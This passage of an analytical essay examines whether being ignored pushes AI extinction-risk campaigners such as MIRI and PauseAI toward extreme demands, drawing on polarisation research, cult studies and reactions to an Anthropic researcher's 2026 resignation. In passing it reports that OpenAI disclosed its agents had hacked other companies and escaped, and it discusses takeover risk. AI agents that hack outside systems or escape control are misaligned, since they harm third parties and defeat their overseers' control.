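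Individual articles suggest how the emphasis of press coverage changed, though no content analysis of the September 2026 coverage seems to exist yet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (February 2024) explicitly set aside the question of whether AI would save or destroy humanity. The day after Coxon resigned, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained p(doom) to general readers and listed several people's estimates. CNN, Fox News and PBS interviewed Coxon, and Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that odds of more than 10% were "not unreasonable".

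Some signs of the change had appeared by October 2025, when Kurtz (2025) asked in *Apocalypse Now?* why the media were "suddenly freaking out" about AI, after *The New York Times* published an article about a prompt that could end the world.

Coverage has grown but has not always become more careful. The 2024 Axios column gave Amodei's estimate as a 10 to 25% chance that AI could destroy humanity, but in the 2026 article the same range referred to "a catastrophic outcome". Advocates make similar mistakes. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median AI researcher sees about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all", but the AI Impacts survey question with that median also counted humanity permanently losing power.

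Ball complains that journalists hardly asked how Coxon and Evan Hubinger could know what they claimed to know. He quotes Bender's similar concern about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". A few interviewers did ask probing questions. Bret Baier of Fox News, for example, asked Coxon whether he had coordinated his resignation with anyone else, and Coxon said no. The 2026 Axios article also quoted Hinton's own warning that anyone who gives such odds is "really just making a wild guess".

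### Distrustful and conservative allies

Some critics take the danger seriously but distrust the companies that warn of it. On 14 September 2026 the digital rights group Fight for the Future called for strict regulation of AI in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Its director, Evan Greer, wants rules that address both present and future harms without undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest companies. She wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts and the people most affected, not to AI executives. Greer takes both the danger and the first three charges seriously. The group has run prominent campaigns against the use of AI in surveillance and warfare, so it would be hard to accuse it of ignoring present harms.

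The movement also has allies on the right. Brendan Steinhauser, who helped build the conservative Tea Party movement, runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for safeguards. His wife, Randan, leads its Faith Coalition. She told Shapira that because God made humans in his own image, believers may have a moral obligation to defend humanity. The couple are Catholic and homeschool their five children, so they hardly fit Greenwood's description of the movement.

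Brendan Steinhauser names Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, as Republicans who took up the issue early. But most of the politicians who responded to Coxon were Democrats. The Daily Wire cites a count of 22 governors, senators and representatives who called for regulation, only three of them Republicans. Shapira was worried enough about this to announce that he was a Republican. Steinhauser thinks Democrats were just quicker to see the politics.

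The response to Coxon was more mixed outside Congress. The investor Bill Ackman called the post worrying, and the writer Alex Berenson wanted a global commission to study the risks, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı*.

### Why Coxon reached people whom MIRI had not

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a year before Coxon resigned. Their claim was more alarming than his, and they had studied the subject for much longer. Yet his thread had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

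This is partly because people tend to believe a statement when the speaker gives something up to make it. MIRI exists to warn about AI, so people expect its warnings. Coxon, by contrast, gave up a valuable job. His colleagues then publicly supported him, and Amodei, whose company he had just accused of irresponsibility, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

Coxon had less inside knowledge than many listeners probably assumed. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets, and he told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, as Free Press Journal reported. He could report that people building AI were privately afraid of it, which an outsider could only have guessed.

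Being an insider can't be the whole explanation, though. Jan Leike was more senior than Coxon when he resigned in 2024 from OpenAI, where he helped lead work on controlling superintelligence. paddo calculates that Coxon's thread got 28 times as many views as Leike's, which would put Leike's at about 6 million. Leike complained that OpenAI was putting new products ahead of safety, while Coxon said that AI could kill everyone within a few years. Coxon also spoke less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies. Supportive nonprofits spread Coxon's thread, but they had been promoting similar warnings for years with much less success, so the timing and plain wording probably mattered more.

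Politicians now rely on insiders in the same way. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by asking how many more of the industry's engineers and scientists would have to speak out before Congress acted. Company employees are well placed to know how fast AI is improving and whether their employer has a plan for aligning a superintelligence. But training today's models gives them no special knowledge of whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, and Coxon's view on that question is not obviously more reliable than that of MIRI or its critics.

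## Why a small, unheeded group might move toward extremes

Some observers think that people who warn of extinction from AI become more extreme because so few others listen. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a version of this argument. It says that safety researchers spent years talking privately with executives and officials but did little to turn the public's worries into political campaigning, and that lobbyists, populist politicians and a few radicalised individuals then filled the gap.

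Nobody seems to have tested this neglect theory on AI campaigners. Researchers have described several ways small groups become more extreme, and neglect could plausibly trigger most of them. But all of them can also happen in a group with plenty of listeners, which is a problem for the theory.

### Discussion among like-minded people

Group polarisation is the tendency of like-minded people to hold more extreme views after discussing a matter. In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, asked people to advise characters in short stories. One was an engineer who could leave a secure job for a better-paid one at a new company that might fail. Participants chose the lowest chance of success at which he should move, first alone and then in groups that discussed the stories and agreed on answers. The groups accepted worse odds than their members had, on average, when answering alone.

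On a few stories, groups became more cautious instead. Later researchers worked out that discussion usually pushes a group further in the direction its members already lean. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that French students admired Charles de Gaulle more and disliked Americans more after discussing each.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this research to politics in a 1999 paper, "The Law of Group Polarization". In 2005 he and two colleagues brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups from each city discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even when members gave their opinions privately.

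A group can move toward extremes without anyone being irrational. Suppose six people each know two arguments that AI will cause extinction and one that it won't, and no two people know the same ones. After they share everything, each knows 12 arguments for and six against, so the margin has grown from one to six. They have good reason to be more worried if the arguments are separate, but not if all 12 come from the same few essays. Groups also polarise when members exchange hardly any information, perhaps because people gain confidence from agreement or want to seem as committed as everyone else.

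If the movement works this way, its members should become more worried after meeting each other and less worried after talking to outsiders. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, the concerned group became slightly less worried, which fits the second prediction. Nobody seems to have tested the first by polling members before and after one of their own conferences.

Some of the movement's gatherings could strengthen a belief without adding any arguments. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a critical personal essay, describes a winter ceremony that nearly 500 people attended in a Berkeley music hall in December 2025. The chandeliers dimmed one by one during songs and speeches about humanity's past and future. At the darkest point, Raymond Arnold, the ceremony's founder, told the room, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He put the chance of an AI catastrophe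 above 50%. The ceremony may have left people more worried, or they may just have found the company comforting.

Polarisation probably slows once people have heard all the arguments. At Nate Soares's Harvard talk, many people who knew little about the subject became more worried, but no self-described expert did. Being ignored would matter mainly if it left members with only each other to talk to, since a group of government advisers who only met each other could polarise just as easily.

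### When the moderates leave

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, offered a different explanation for why some groups become more fanatical after a shock. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by letting the fastest ones escape. Each takes more than its share of the energy, so the average energy of the rest falls. Yudkowsky suggested that groups can lose their doubters in the same way. The first to leave are often those who had been restraining the others, and the average commitment rises without any remaining member changing their mind.

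The table follows an imaginary group whose five members give different estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction.

| Stage | Members' estimates | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 50% |
| After the two least worried members leave | 50%, 70%, 90% | 70% |
| After five newcomers join, all at 20% | 50%, 70%, 90% and five at 20% | about 39% |

A journalist who surveyed the group at the second stage would report that it had become much more extreme, and one who surveyed it at the third would report that it had become more moderate. Both would be right about the average, even though the three original members who stayed would have given the same answers throughout. If many of the people who took up the cause after Jacob Coxon's resignation hold moderate views, the movement's average estimate may likewise have fallen without its core members changing their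 views.

Departures can also change the minds of the members who stay. At the second stage, the member at 50% is the group's biggest doubter and hears arguments mostly from people who are more worried. If that member leaves too, the mean rises to 80%. Yudkowsky warned that a group that expels its oddballs will soon see other members as oddballs. He recommended waiting to expel anyone until well after it seems justified, and keeping a few articulate dissenters so that milder disagreement looks normal.

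The evidence in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* is anecdotal. When the novelist Ayn Rand's affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden became known, many of her followers left with him, and those who stayed were reportedly more fanatical. On a mailing list that Yudkowsky belonged to, a few left-wing members insulted the libertarians until most of them left or stopped posting, and the list's views moved to the left. Outsiders were not ignoring either group.

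The theory also depends on who leaves. Neglect could drive out moderates who want results, but it could just as well drive out the most frightened members, who may despair. Success can remove moderates too. If people with middling estimates of the risk take jobs at Anthropic or in government, the campaign groups they leave will become more extreme on average, even if ministers listen to those groups.

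Organisations sometimes lose their more extreme members too. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down. His departure presumably made the center more moderate on average, but he still campaigns elsewhere, so the movement as a whole may be no more moderate.

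### What happened when the flying saucers didn't come

One of Yudkowsky's examples came from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the best-known study of believers whose prediction fails. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said aliens had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers.

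According to their book, the group had made little effort to attract converts before the date. When no saucer or flood came, Martin announced that her followers had spread so much goodness that God had called off the disaster, and the group eagerly contacted the press. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what has happened. He argued that people who had sacrificed a great deal for the prophecy could not bear to give it up, so they looked for converts whose agreement would reassure them.

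In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that this account is largely false. The group had been looking for converts for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had written to more than 50 editors and publishers, and a magazine printed his letter in September. In their own notes, the researchers described a "vigorous attempt" to win over some teenage boys before the date passed.

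Kelly also shows that the book treated similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery plot salesman, which the authors presented as part of a quiet period. On 18 December, after the first promised rescue did not happen, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, which the authors presented as a sign of growing enthusiasm.

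The researchers strongly influenced the group they studied. Martin called Riecken "the favorite son of the Most God". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. He then came back and declared that his doubts were gone, and she brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer pretended to receive messages from aliens.

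The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up. Later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defense of the prophecy. Later studies of other groups mostly failed to find what Festinger had described. A Pentecostal group made no new effort to find converts after its predicted apocalypse did not happen, and a Baha'i group became smaller and less enthusiastic. The Jehovah's Witnesses survived a failed prediction for 1975, as Yudkowsky had written, but a study of Dutch Witnesses found that the failure harmed their recruiting.

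Kelly probably goes too far in suggesting that belief simply ended. Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in alien messages, and Aaron Gulyas, a historian who studies UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that their commitment to UFOs had deepened. Kelly anticipates this objection and answers that the book claimed they had kept believing one particular prophecy. Gulyas also thinks the study's flaws weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly supposes. He seems right, since psychologists have tested the idea in many laboratory experiments, though with mixed results.

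In the more ordinary story that survives, casual followers leave quickly and a few committed people drop the failed prediction but keep the worldview behind it. The book itself mentions a woman who went out for a drink with her boyfriend and never came back. This fits the first half of Yudkowsky's theory, that doubters leave first, but soon no group was left to become more fanatical. This evidence suggests that if AI has not killed anyone by 2030, the most likely result is a smaller movement whose leaders still think superintelligence is dangerous.

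The case is less useful for understanding groups that are ignored, because Martin's followers, if anything, got too much attention. Newspapers mocked them, and local children gathered outside to shout "Blast off".

### Isolation and rivalry

In *Clandestine Political Violence* (2013), the political scientist Donatella della Porta studied how some activists end up in violent underground groups. She compared left-wing groups in Italy and Germany, Italian neo-fascists, Basque separatists and Islamist militants, drawing partly on participants' life stories. Early on, harsh policing persuaded some activists that peaceful protest was useless. Rival organisations also competed for the same supporters, and some tried to stand out through more radical action. Existing friendships then drew people into militant circles.

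Once a group went underground, secrecy made it more extreme. Members lost touch with friends who disagreed with them. They spent more of their effort on avoiding arrest and raising money, and their political writing became harder for outsiders to understand.

Parts of this could apply to AI campaigners. Stop AI is much smaller than PauseAI, it demands more, and its members are willing to be arrested, as one would expect of a small group trying to distinguish itself from a larger rival. But two groups are too few to show a pattern, and Stop AI's members may simply think lawful protest is too slow.

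Della Porta's account differs from the neglect theory because the Italian and German left-wing groups grew out of mass protest movements that governments had noticed and tried to control. With Sidney Tarrow, she found that political violence in Italy became more prominent as the protest wave of the late 1960s and early 1970s declined, when ordinary supporters were leaving and the remaining activists competed for those who stayed. If the same applies to AI, the riskiest time may come after the public loses interest in the warnings of September 2026, rather than during the years when few people had heard of them.

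### When the stakes seem to outweigh everything else

Someone who believes humanity's survival is at stake may feel that ordinary limits on behaviour no longer apply. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known calculation of these stakes in a 2013 paper arguing that reducing existential risk should be a global priority. He assumed that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future if humanity survives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 100 million lives on average. Compared with that, the harm from blocking a road or even injuring someone looks tiny.

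Bostrom did not recommend either, and the arithmetic doesn't justify it. The huge number multiplies the harm an action might do as well as the good. Suppose an attack on an AI company has a one in a million chance of preventing extinction, but a two in a million chance of causing it by discrediting the people who are trying to prevent it. The attack then does more harm than good on average, however many future lives are at stake. Nobody can estimate such tiny probabilities well enough to know which is larger.

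A long argument is also less certain than each of its steps. If someone is 90% sure of each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. Many people would add that some acts, such as murder, are wrong regardless of the arithmetic.

People can follow this line of thought without having been ignored, including someone who has just heard of superintelligence or who works for a prime minister. Being ignored might still make it more tempting, because someone who thinks that every lawful method has failed will see less to lose by breaking the law.

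Very few people seem to turn to violence because they believe the stakes are large. Transformer points out that climate activists have warned of catastrophe for decades without the attacks on oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. The comparison is imperfect, because most climate scientists don't predict that everyone will die. But thousands of people now think extinction from AI has a high probability, and nearly all of them respond by doing research, campaigning, giving money or getting on with their lives.

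### Why rationalist circles produced cult-like groups

Several of these influences appear together in Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people with links to small groups that had gone badly wrong, along with others who knew the community's early history. At Leverage Research, an independent organisation studying psychology, staff used "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes passing between people. Many came to believe in the occult, and rival factions fought each other with rituals. The leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, taught that everyone was selfish and deceitful. The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists, have been linked to six violent deaths.

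Isolation made the problems worse. Leverage's researchers lived together and mostly dated and socialised with each other, and the organisation handled their mail. Other rationalists disapproved of Leverage, so its staff had to defend or apologise for their work at parties, and they went to fewer of them. Of everything in the essay, this comes closest to supporting the neglect theory, though the disapproval came from fellow rationalists rather than the public. Brennan advises people to stay friends with anyone in such a group and not to make them defend it.

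High stakes also contributed. Brennan describes people who expect AI to cause extinction but lack the skills or mental health to get a job preventing it. Some are rejected repeatedly or drift between badly run charities, and the unlucky ones join a group that promises to fix them or gives them a heroic role. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians said that in such a role "every action has great meaning", so an argument about the dishes can feel as serious as a gunfight with the police.

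The same belief helped other people. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he moved into an early rationalist group house. He got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities. Brennan found that groups stayed healthier when they had practical tasks they could clearly fail at. Leverage's teams with practical projects, such as launching a cryptocurrency, did better than those that held ten-hour conversations about each other's minds.

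Most interviewees rejected the common academic view that a leader's manipulation matters more than what members believe. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, which means working out what a belief implies and acting on it. Brennan thinks the Zizians became violent because they really believed a theory of decision-making under which you should always escalate when threatened. Brennan admits this is partly guesswork, since the group has no former members to interview.

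Ten interviews about groups that went wrong can't show whether rationalists form more of them than other people do. One interviewee suspected that rationalists' failures are just more interesting to read about. Leverage and Black Lotus are also poor examples of groups becoming extreme about AI, because their strangest beliefs concerned demons and human nature.

### Other explanations, and how to tell them apart

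The simplest alternative explanation is that advocates make extreme demands because they sincerely believe the risk is high. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, as Soares does, has an obvious reason to want a worldwide ban, even if politicians listen to him politely. Evan Hubinger and Geoffrey Hinton give odds that would alarm most people, and neither has been ignored. Duncan notes that the rationalists look obscure from outside Silicon Valley but have friends and former members throughout the AI industry, so important people may have been listening to them even when the public was not.

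But how dangerous people think AI is doesn't by itself determine what they demand. Hubinger, for example, still works at Anthropic. People's demands also depend on what they think could avert the danger.

Unusual views could also make people marginal, rather than the other way round. Laughead lost his job at a university health centre because he promoted Martin's teachings too aggressively. Losing it may then have strengthened his belief. On the night the saucers failed to come, he told Riecken, "I've cut every bridge," and added that he could not afford to doubt. This loop resembles the one in the neglect theory, but it began with his beliefs. His remark is also weak evidence, because Riecken had just begged him for reassurance.

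In *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, funnyfranco (2025), a pseudonymous writer within the AI safety movement, complains that safety researchers will discuss how hard alignment is but shut out anyone who says that extinction is inevitable. He published his argument for inevitability before the rejections he describes, so they can't have led him to it. He also responded mildly. He decided that researchers were trapped by their careers and funding, and wrote that this had given him the patience to keep trying. Readers may have ignored him because they found his argument weak, and one person's experience proves little. But if his account is accurate, the movement sometimes discourages its most pessimistic members, which should slow polarisation.

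The explanations predict different things about the same people over time.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Neglect makes people more extreme | People harden their demands after a rebuff and soften them when officials listen, with no new evidence about AI |
| Extreme demands follow from high estimates | People's demands rise and fall with their estimates, which change with the evidence about AI and not with who is listening |
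| Unusual views make people marginal | People held their views before anyone shut them out |
| Moderates leave | The group's average rises, but the members who stay give the same answers as before |

More than one of these explanations could be true. To find out which are, a researcher would have to question the same people every few months, including those who leave the group, and ask separately about their estimates of the risk, their demands and the tactics they would accept. Averaging the answers of whoever attends a meeting would not show this.

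September 2026 is an imperfect test of whether neglect drives people to extremes. The public suddenly started listening, so if neglect had been the cause, long-standing members should have become more moderate. But OpenAI had disclosed its agents' escape less than two months before, which gave the same members a new reason to worry. If their demands stayed extreme, attention may have made no difference, or it may have calmed them while the news about AI alarmed them.

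An experiment would avoid this problem. A campaign group with more volunteers than meetings could draw lots to decide who speaks to a politician, and ask all the volunteers the same questions before and after the meetings. If those who missed out became keener on extreme demands or illegal protest than those who got a hearing, neglect would be the likely reason, because only chance decided who got a meeting. Finding no difference would not rule the theory out, since missing one meeting is much milder than being ignored for twenty years.

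## How the movement's demands changed, and whether neglect explains it

Nobody has run an experiment to test whether neglect made the movement's demands more extreme, but its leaders have stated publicly what they wanted at each stage since 2000, so we can compare their demands with the size of their audience. During the two decades when hardly anyone was listening, they mostly asked for research. Yudkowsky called for an enforced worldwide halt in 2023, just as the public was taking an interest.

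### Two decades of asking for research

MIRI's founders first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and that the institute turned to alignment in about 2003. It then spent several years building communities concerned with existential risk, including the rationalists, before moving to theoretical research and, in 2017, to a more practical programme. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed".

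In those years MIRI spoke mainly to people who might do the technical work, while donors elsewhere in the movement funded quiet efforts to persuade elites. MIRI had much more hope for a technical solution than for an international agreement to stop AI, which it thought would be very hard to achieve.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, about eight months before ChatGPT's release, Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard", and that people should instead help it die with slightly more dignity. Although the essay appeared on April Fools' Day, a colleague later explained that only the title and the last answer were jokes.

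Yudkowsky defined "dignity" mathematically, using humanity's odds of survival (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving). Each doubling of those odds adds one unit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1. Raising it from 0.1% to 0.2% also roughly doubles them, so it adds about as much dignity, even though the chance of survival rises by only 0.1 percentage points. On this scale, someone who thinks the situation is almost hopeless still has a reason to do useful work.

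The essay expressed an extreme belief but made no extreme demand. Yudkowsky told readers not to run through the streets wailing, not to lie to keep people calm, and not to back a "harebrained" scheme just because everyone would otherwise die. He wrote that he would not break his ethical rules for plans that would fail anyway. He did not ask for a ban either. He thought that if Google DeepMind and Anthropic listened and stopped, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

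Many people in his own community objected. One replied, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, that even if the odds were as bad as Yudkowsky thought, his framing was "demotivating and depressing". (In card games, an "out" is a card that could still rescue a losing hand.)

### A halt backed by force

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause, and Yudkowsky refused to sign its letter. He wrote in *Time* that the letter was better than nothing but was "asking for too little" (Yudkowsky 2023, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*). He wanted governments to stop large training runs everywhere and indefinitely, with no exception for their own armed forces. They would shut down the biggest clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient.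 If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wanted other governments to be willing to destroy it in an air strike. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

He wrote this because he thought people might finally listen. Friends had told him that people outside the industry often reacted to the warning by saying "maybe we should not build AGI, then", which gave him "a tiny flash of hope". Until then he had assumed the idea had no popular support. A LessWrong reader discussing *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* had also noticed that what seemed possible to talk about had changed a lot over the previous few weeks. The article was *Time*'s most visited page for a week, according to Bourgon, and the subject came up at a White House press briefing.

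Some coverage was hostile. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his remedy might cause. The headline was blunt but roughly accurate, since he had ranked preventing extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* drew 75 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers disagreed about whether the proposal was unusual. Defenders compared it to enforcing a ban on biological weapons. One pointed out that Israel had bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia.

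One critic thought the plan reasonable for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20%. Suppose enforcement would halve the chance of extinction but add 20 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. Someone who starts at 99% would expect enforcement to cut the risk of extinction by about 50 points, while someone who starts at 20% would expect a cut of only 10. They could reach opposite conclusions about the air strikes even if they agreed about everything except the original probability.

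### From research to campaigning

During 2023 MIRI made policy and communications a higher priority than research, and in January 2024 Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected, and in a poll in autumn 2023 the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. MIRI had also become more hopeful about persuading people. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had opened a meeting on AI by asking everyone invited for their p(doom), which Bourgon would not have predicted a year earlier.

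MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If they would not, Bourgon wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop AI development later. He still thought success very unlikely, but every other plan he knew of looked worse. By May 2024, MIRI was telling supporters that "nothing less" than a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development would prevent disaster.

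Yudkowsky and Soares took this case to a general audience in their book of September 2025. It became a bestseller, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published two months after the book, sets out MIRI's proposed treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would limit the size of training runs and ban research leading toward superintelligence. The plan relies heavily on verification because the two countries don't trust each other. People could keep using today's safe AI systems. Scher and colleagues admitted that governments did not yet have the political will to sign.

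In August 2026 Soares told a Brazilian magazine that the two countries should treat advanced AI chips like the material for nuclear bombs, with known locations and international monitoring (Exame, *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes*, 2026). In an interview published on 21 October, he put the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50%. He also said he could imagine favouring air strikes on Canadian data centres if those centres had a real chance of producing a superintelligence (Gioino, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, 2026). He wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI but keep specialised uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars (IBTimes UK, *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*).

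### Insiders and campaigners

Many people who share MIRI's fears never joined its call for a halt and kept working inside AI companies and governments. Transformer credits this "inside game" with several gains. Advocates helped get testing and transparency requirements into the European Union's AI Act, and the British government's AI Security Institute hired experts from leading companies to evaluate models. Safety researchers inside the companies won computing power for alignment work.

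Insiders argue that they need access and credibility, and that a mass movement would make them lose both. The writer Anton Leicht fears that campaigning would tie serious organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters" and promote unworkable policies. A dissenting note from inside MIRI, included in Bourgon's announcement, argued that over the next one to three years, technical arguments aimed at company decision-makers and government advisers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Company staff have a further reason to keep building. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, put it as "You can't do safety from second place". Zvi Mowshowitz gave a section of his newsletter *AI #189* (October 2026) the opposite title, "You can do safety from second place".

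Campaigners reply that insiders' gains are easy to undo. President Trump, for example, revoked a Biden order that had made AI companies more transparent. Campaigners also worry about "safetywashing", in which a company uses its safety research for publicity while building more dangerous systems at full speed. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US thinks some safety advocates wrongly divide AI companies into good guys and bad guys when all of them are in the same race.

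Working inside an institution can also make it harder to speak freely. Shapira (2026), in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, interviewed Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who had spent a year as a communications officer at the AI Security Institute and left so she could say what she thought.

Jacob Coxon faced the same choice. He contacted Soares a day or two before resigning, and Soares suggested that he consider organising his colleagues instead of leaving. Gioino reports that Soares later said, "I'm super glad that he ignored my advice." Coxon spoke out as campaigners do, but people listened partly because he had been an insider, so campaigners and insiders seem to need each other more than they admit.

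### The alarm of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, published a report on progress at Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. Judging by test scores, they concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. The report frightened people who already expected AI to speed up its own development.

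Mother Jones collected some of their reactions. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, said it seemed that an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all". Paul Christiano, who by then sat on OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Cotra is married to Christiano, and METR wrote the report, so the three opinions are not really independent.

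The evidence was also incomplete. Anthropic had removed the most important data from the report as proprietary, and Cotra herself called for far more concrete evidence. Later that month OpenAI published fuller data about its own research and found, on a similar measure, only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. Even people who worry about extinction still commonly thought such dangers were probably a few years away.

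Greater alarm did not always lead to bigger demands. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argued that without a slowdown, superintelligence would probably arrive around early 2028. He cited a calculation that AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for about March 2027. He urged campaigners to press AI companies instead of working on a treaty, because he thought most campaign plans would take effect too late. He wanted the companies to slow sharply or pause within 6 to 12 months, without waiting for governments. He said others could lobby California, but thought lobbying in Washington was worth a try only if there was an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

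In 2023 the median MIRI researcher expected AGI to take nine years, and MIRI wanted an international agreement. Jurkovic expects superintelligence much sooner, which would leave less time for a treaty, and treaties take years. He asks for something companies could do on their own.

### How well neglect fits the timing

If neglect means having few listeners, the theory that neglect explains the change mostly doesn't fit the order of events. MIRI had its smallest audience in its first two decades, when it was asking for research. Yudkowsky demanded a halt after hearing that the public was receptive, and MIRI adopted that goal partly because his article was so well received.

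"Death with Dignity" is the best evidence for the theory, because it came after about twenty years of warnings that few people took seriously. But Yudkowsky despaired mainly because alignment research was failing, and he wrote that the problem was not primarily one of "just getting people to listen". He also asked for less in the essay than he had before. If neglect contributed to his despair, it did not lead directly to an extreme demand.

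A defender of the theory could answer that advocates grow frustrated while they are ignored and express it once someone gives them a platform. The *Time* article offers some support for this, since Yudkowsky contrasted the public's sensible reaction with twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously. That may be why he turned from engineers to governments. But this version of the theory could explain an extreme demand made either before or after people started listening, so the timing of the demands can't be evidence against it.

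Neglect could also mean having listeners but no effect. The Los Angeles Times wrote in *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) that Yudkowsky had tried for years to publicise the danger "with little luck", a phrase loose enough to cover this meaning.

Plenty of people had read his article, so the luck he lacked was in getting results. But no government halted AI development in 2022, 2023 or 2025. Because that failure was constant, it can't by itself explain why the demand changed when it did.

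The theory also predicts that people will soften when others start listening. Soares's two interviews in 2026 offer a small test, because the surge of attention in September came between them, and OpenAI had disclosed its agents' escape before both. In August he wanted governments to stop the race to superintelligence, and in October he still did. But the interviewers asked different questions, and he is only one person. MIRI's treaty looks more accommodating than the *Time* article, in which Yudkowsky considered a single exception, for AI trained on biology, and was ready to drop it. The difference could come from being heard, or just from having more staff and time to work out the details.

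Evidence of faster AI progress explains more of the timing. MIRI's staff became more pessimistic after GPT-4, and the alarm of November 2026 followed METR's report within days. The MIRI case is hard to interpret because public interest was rising at the same time. The November case is clearer, because the claim had been national news for two months and the people raising the alarm included a member of OpenAI's board. They may have amplified the fear by talking to each other. It would be useful to know whether their estimates fell after OpenAI published its more modest figures.

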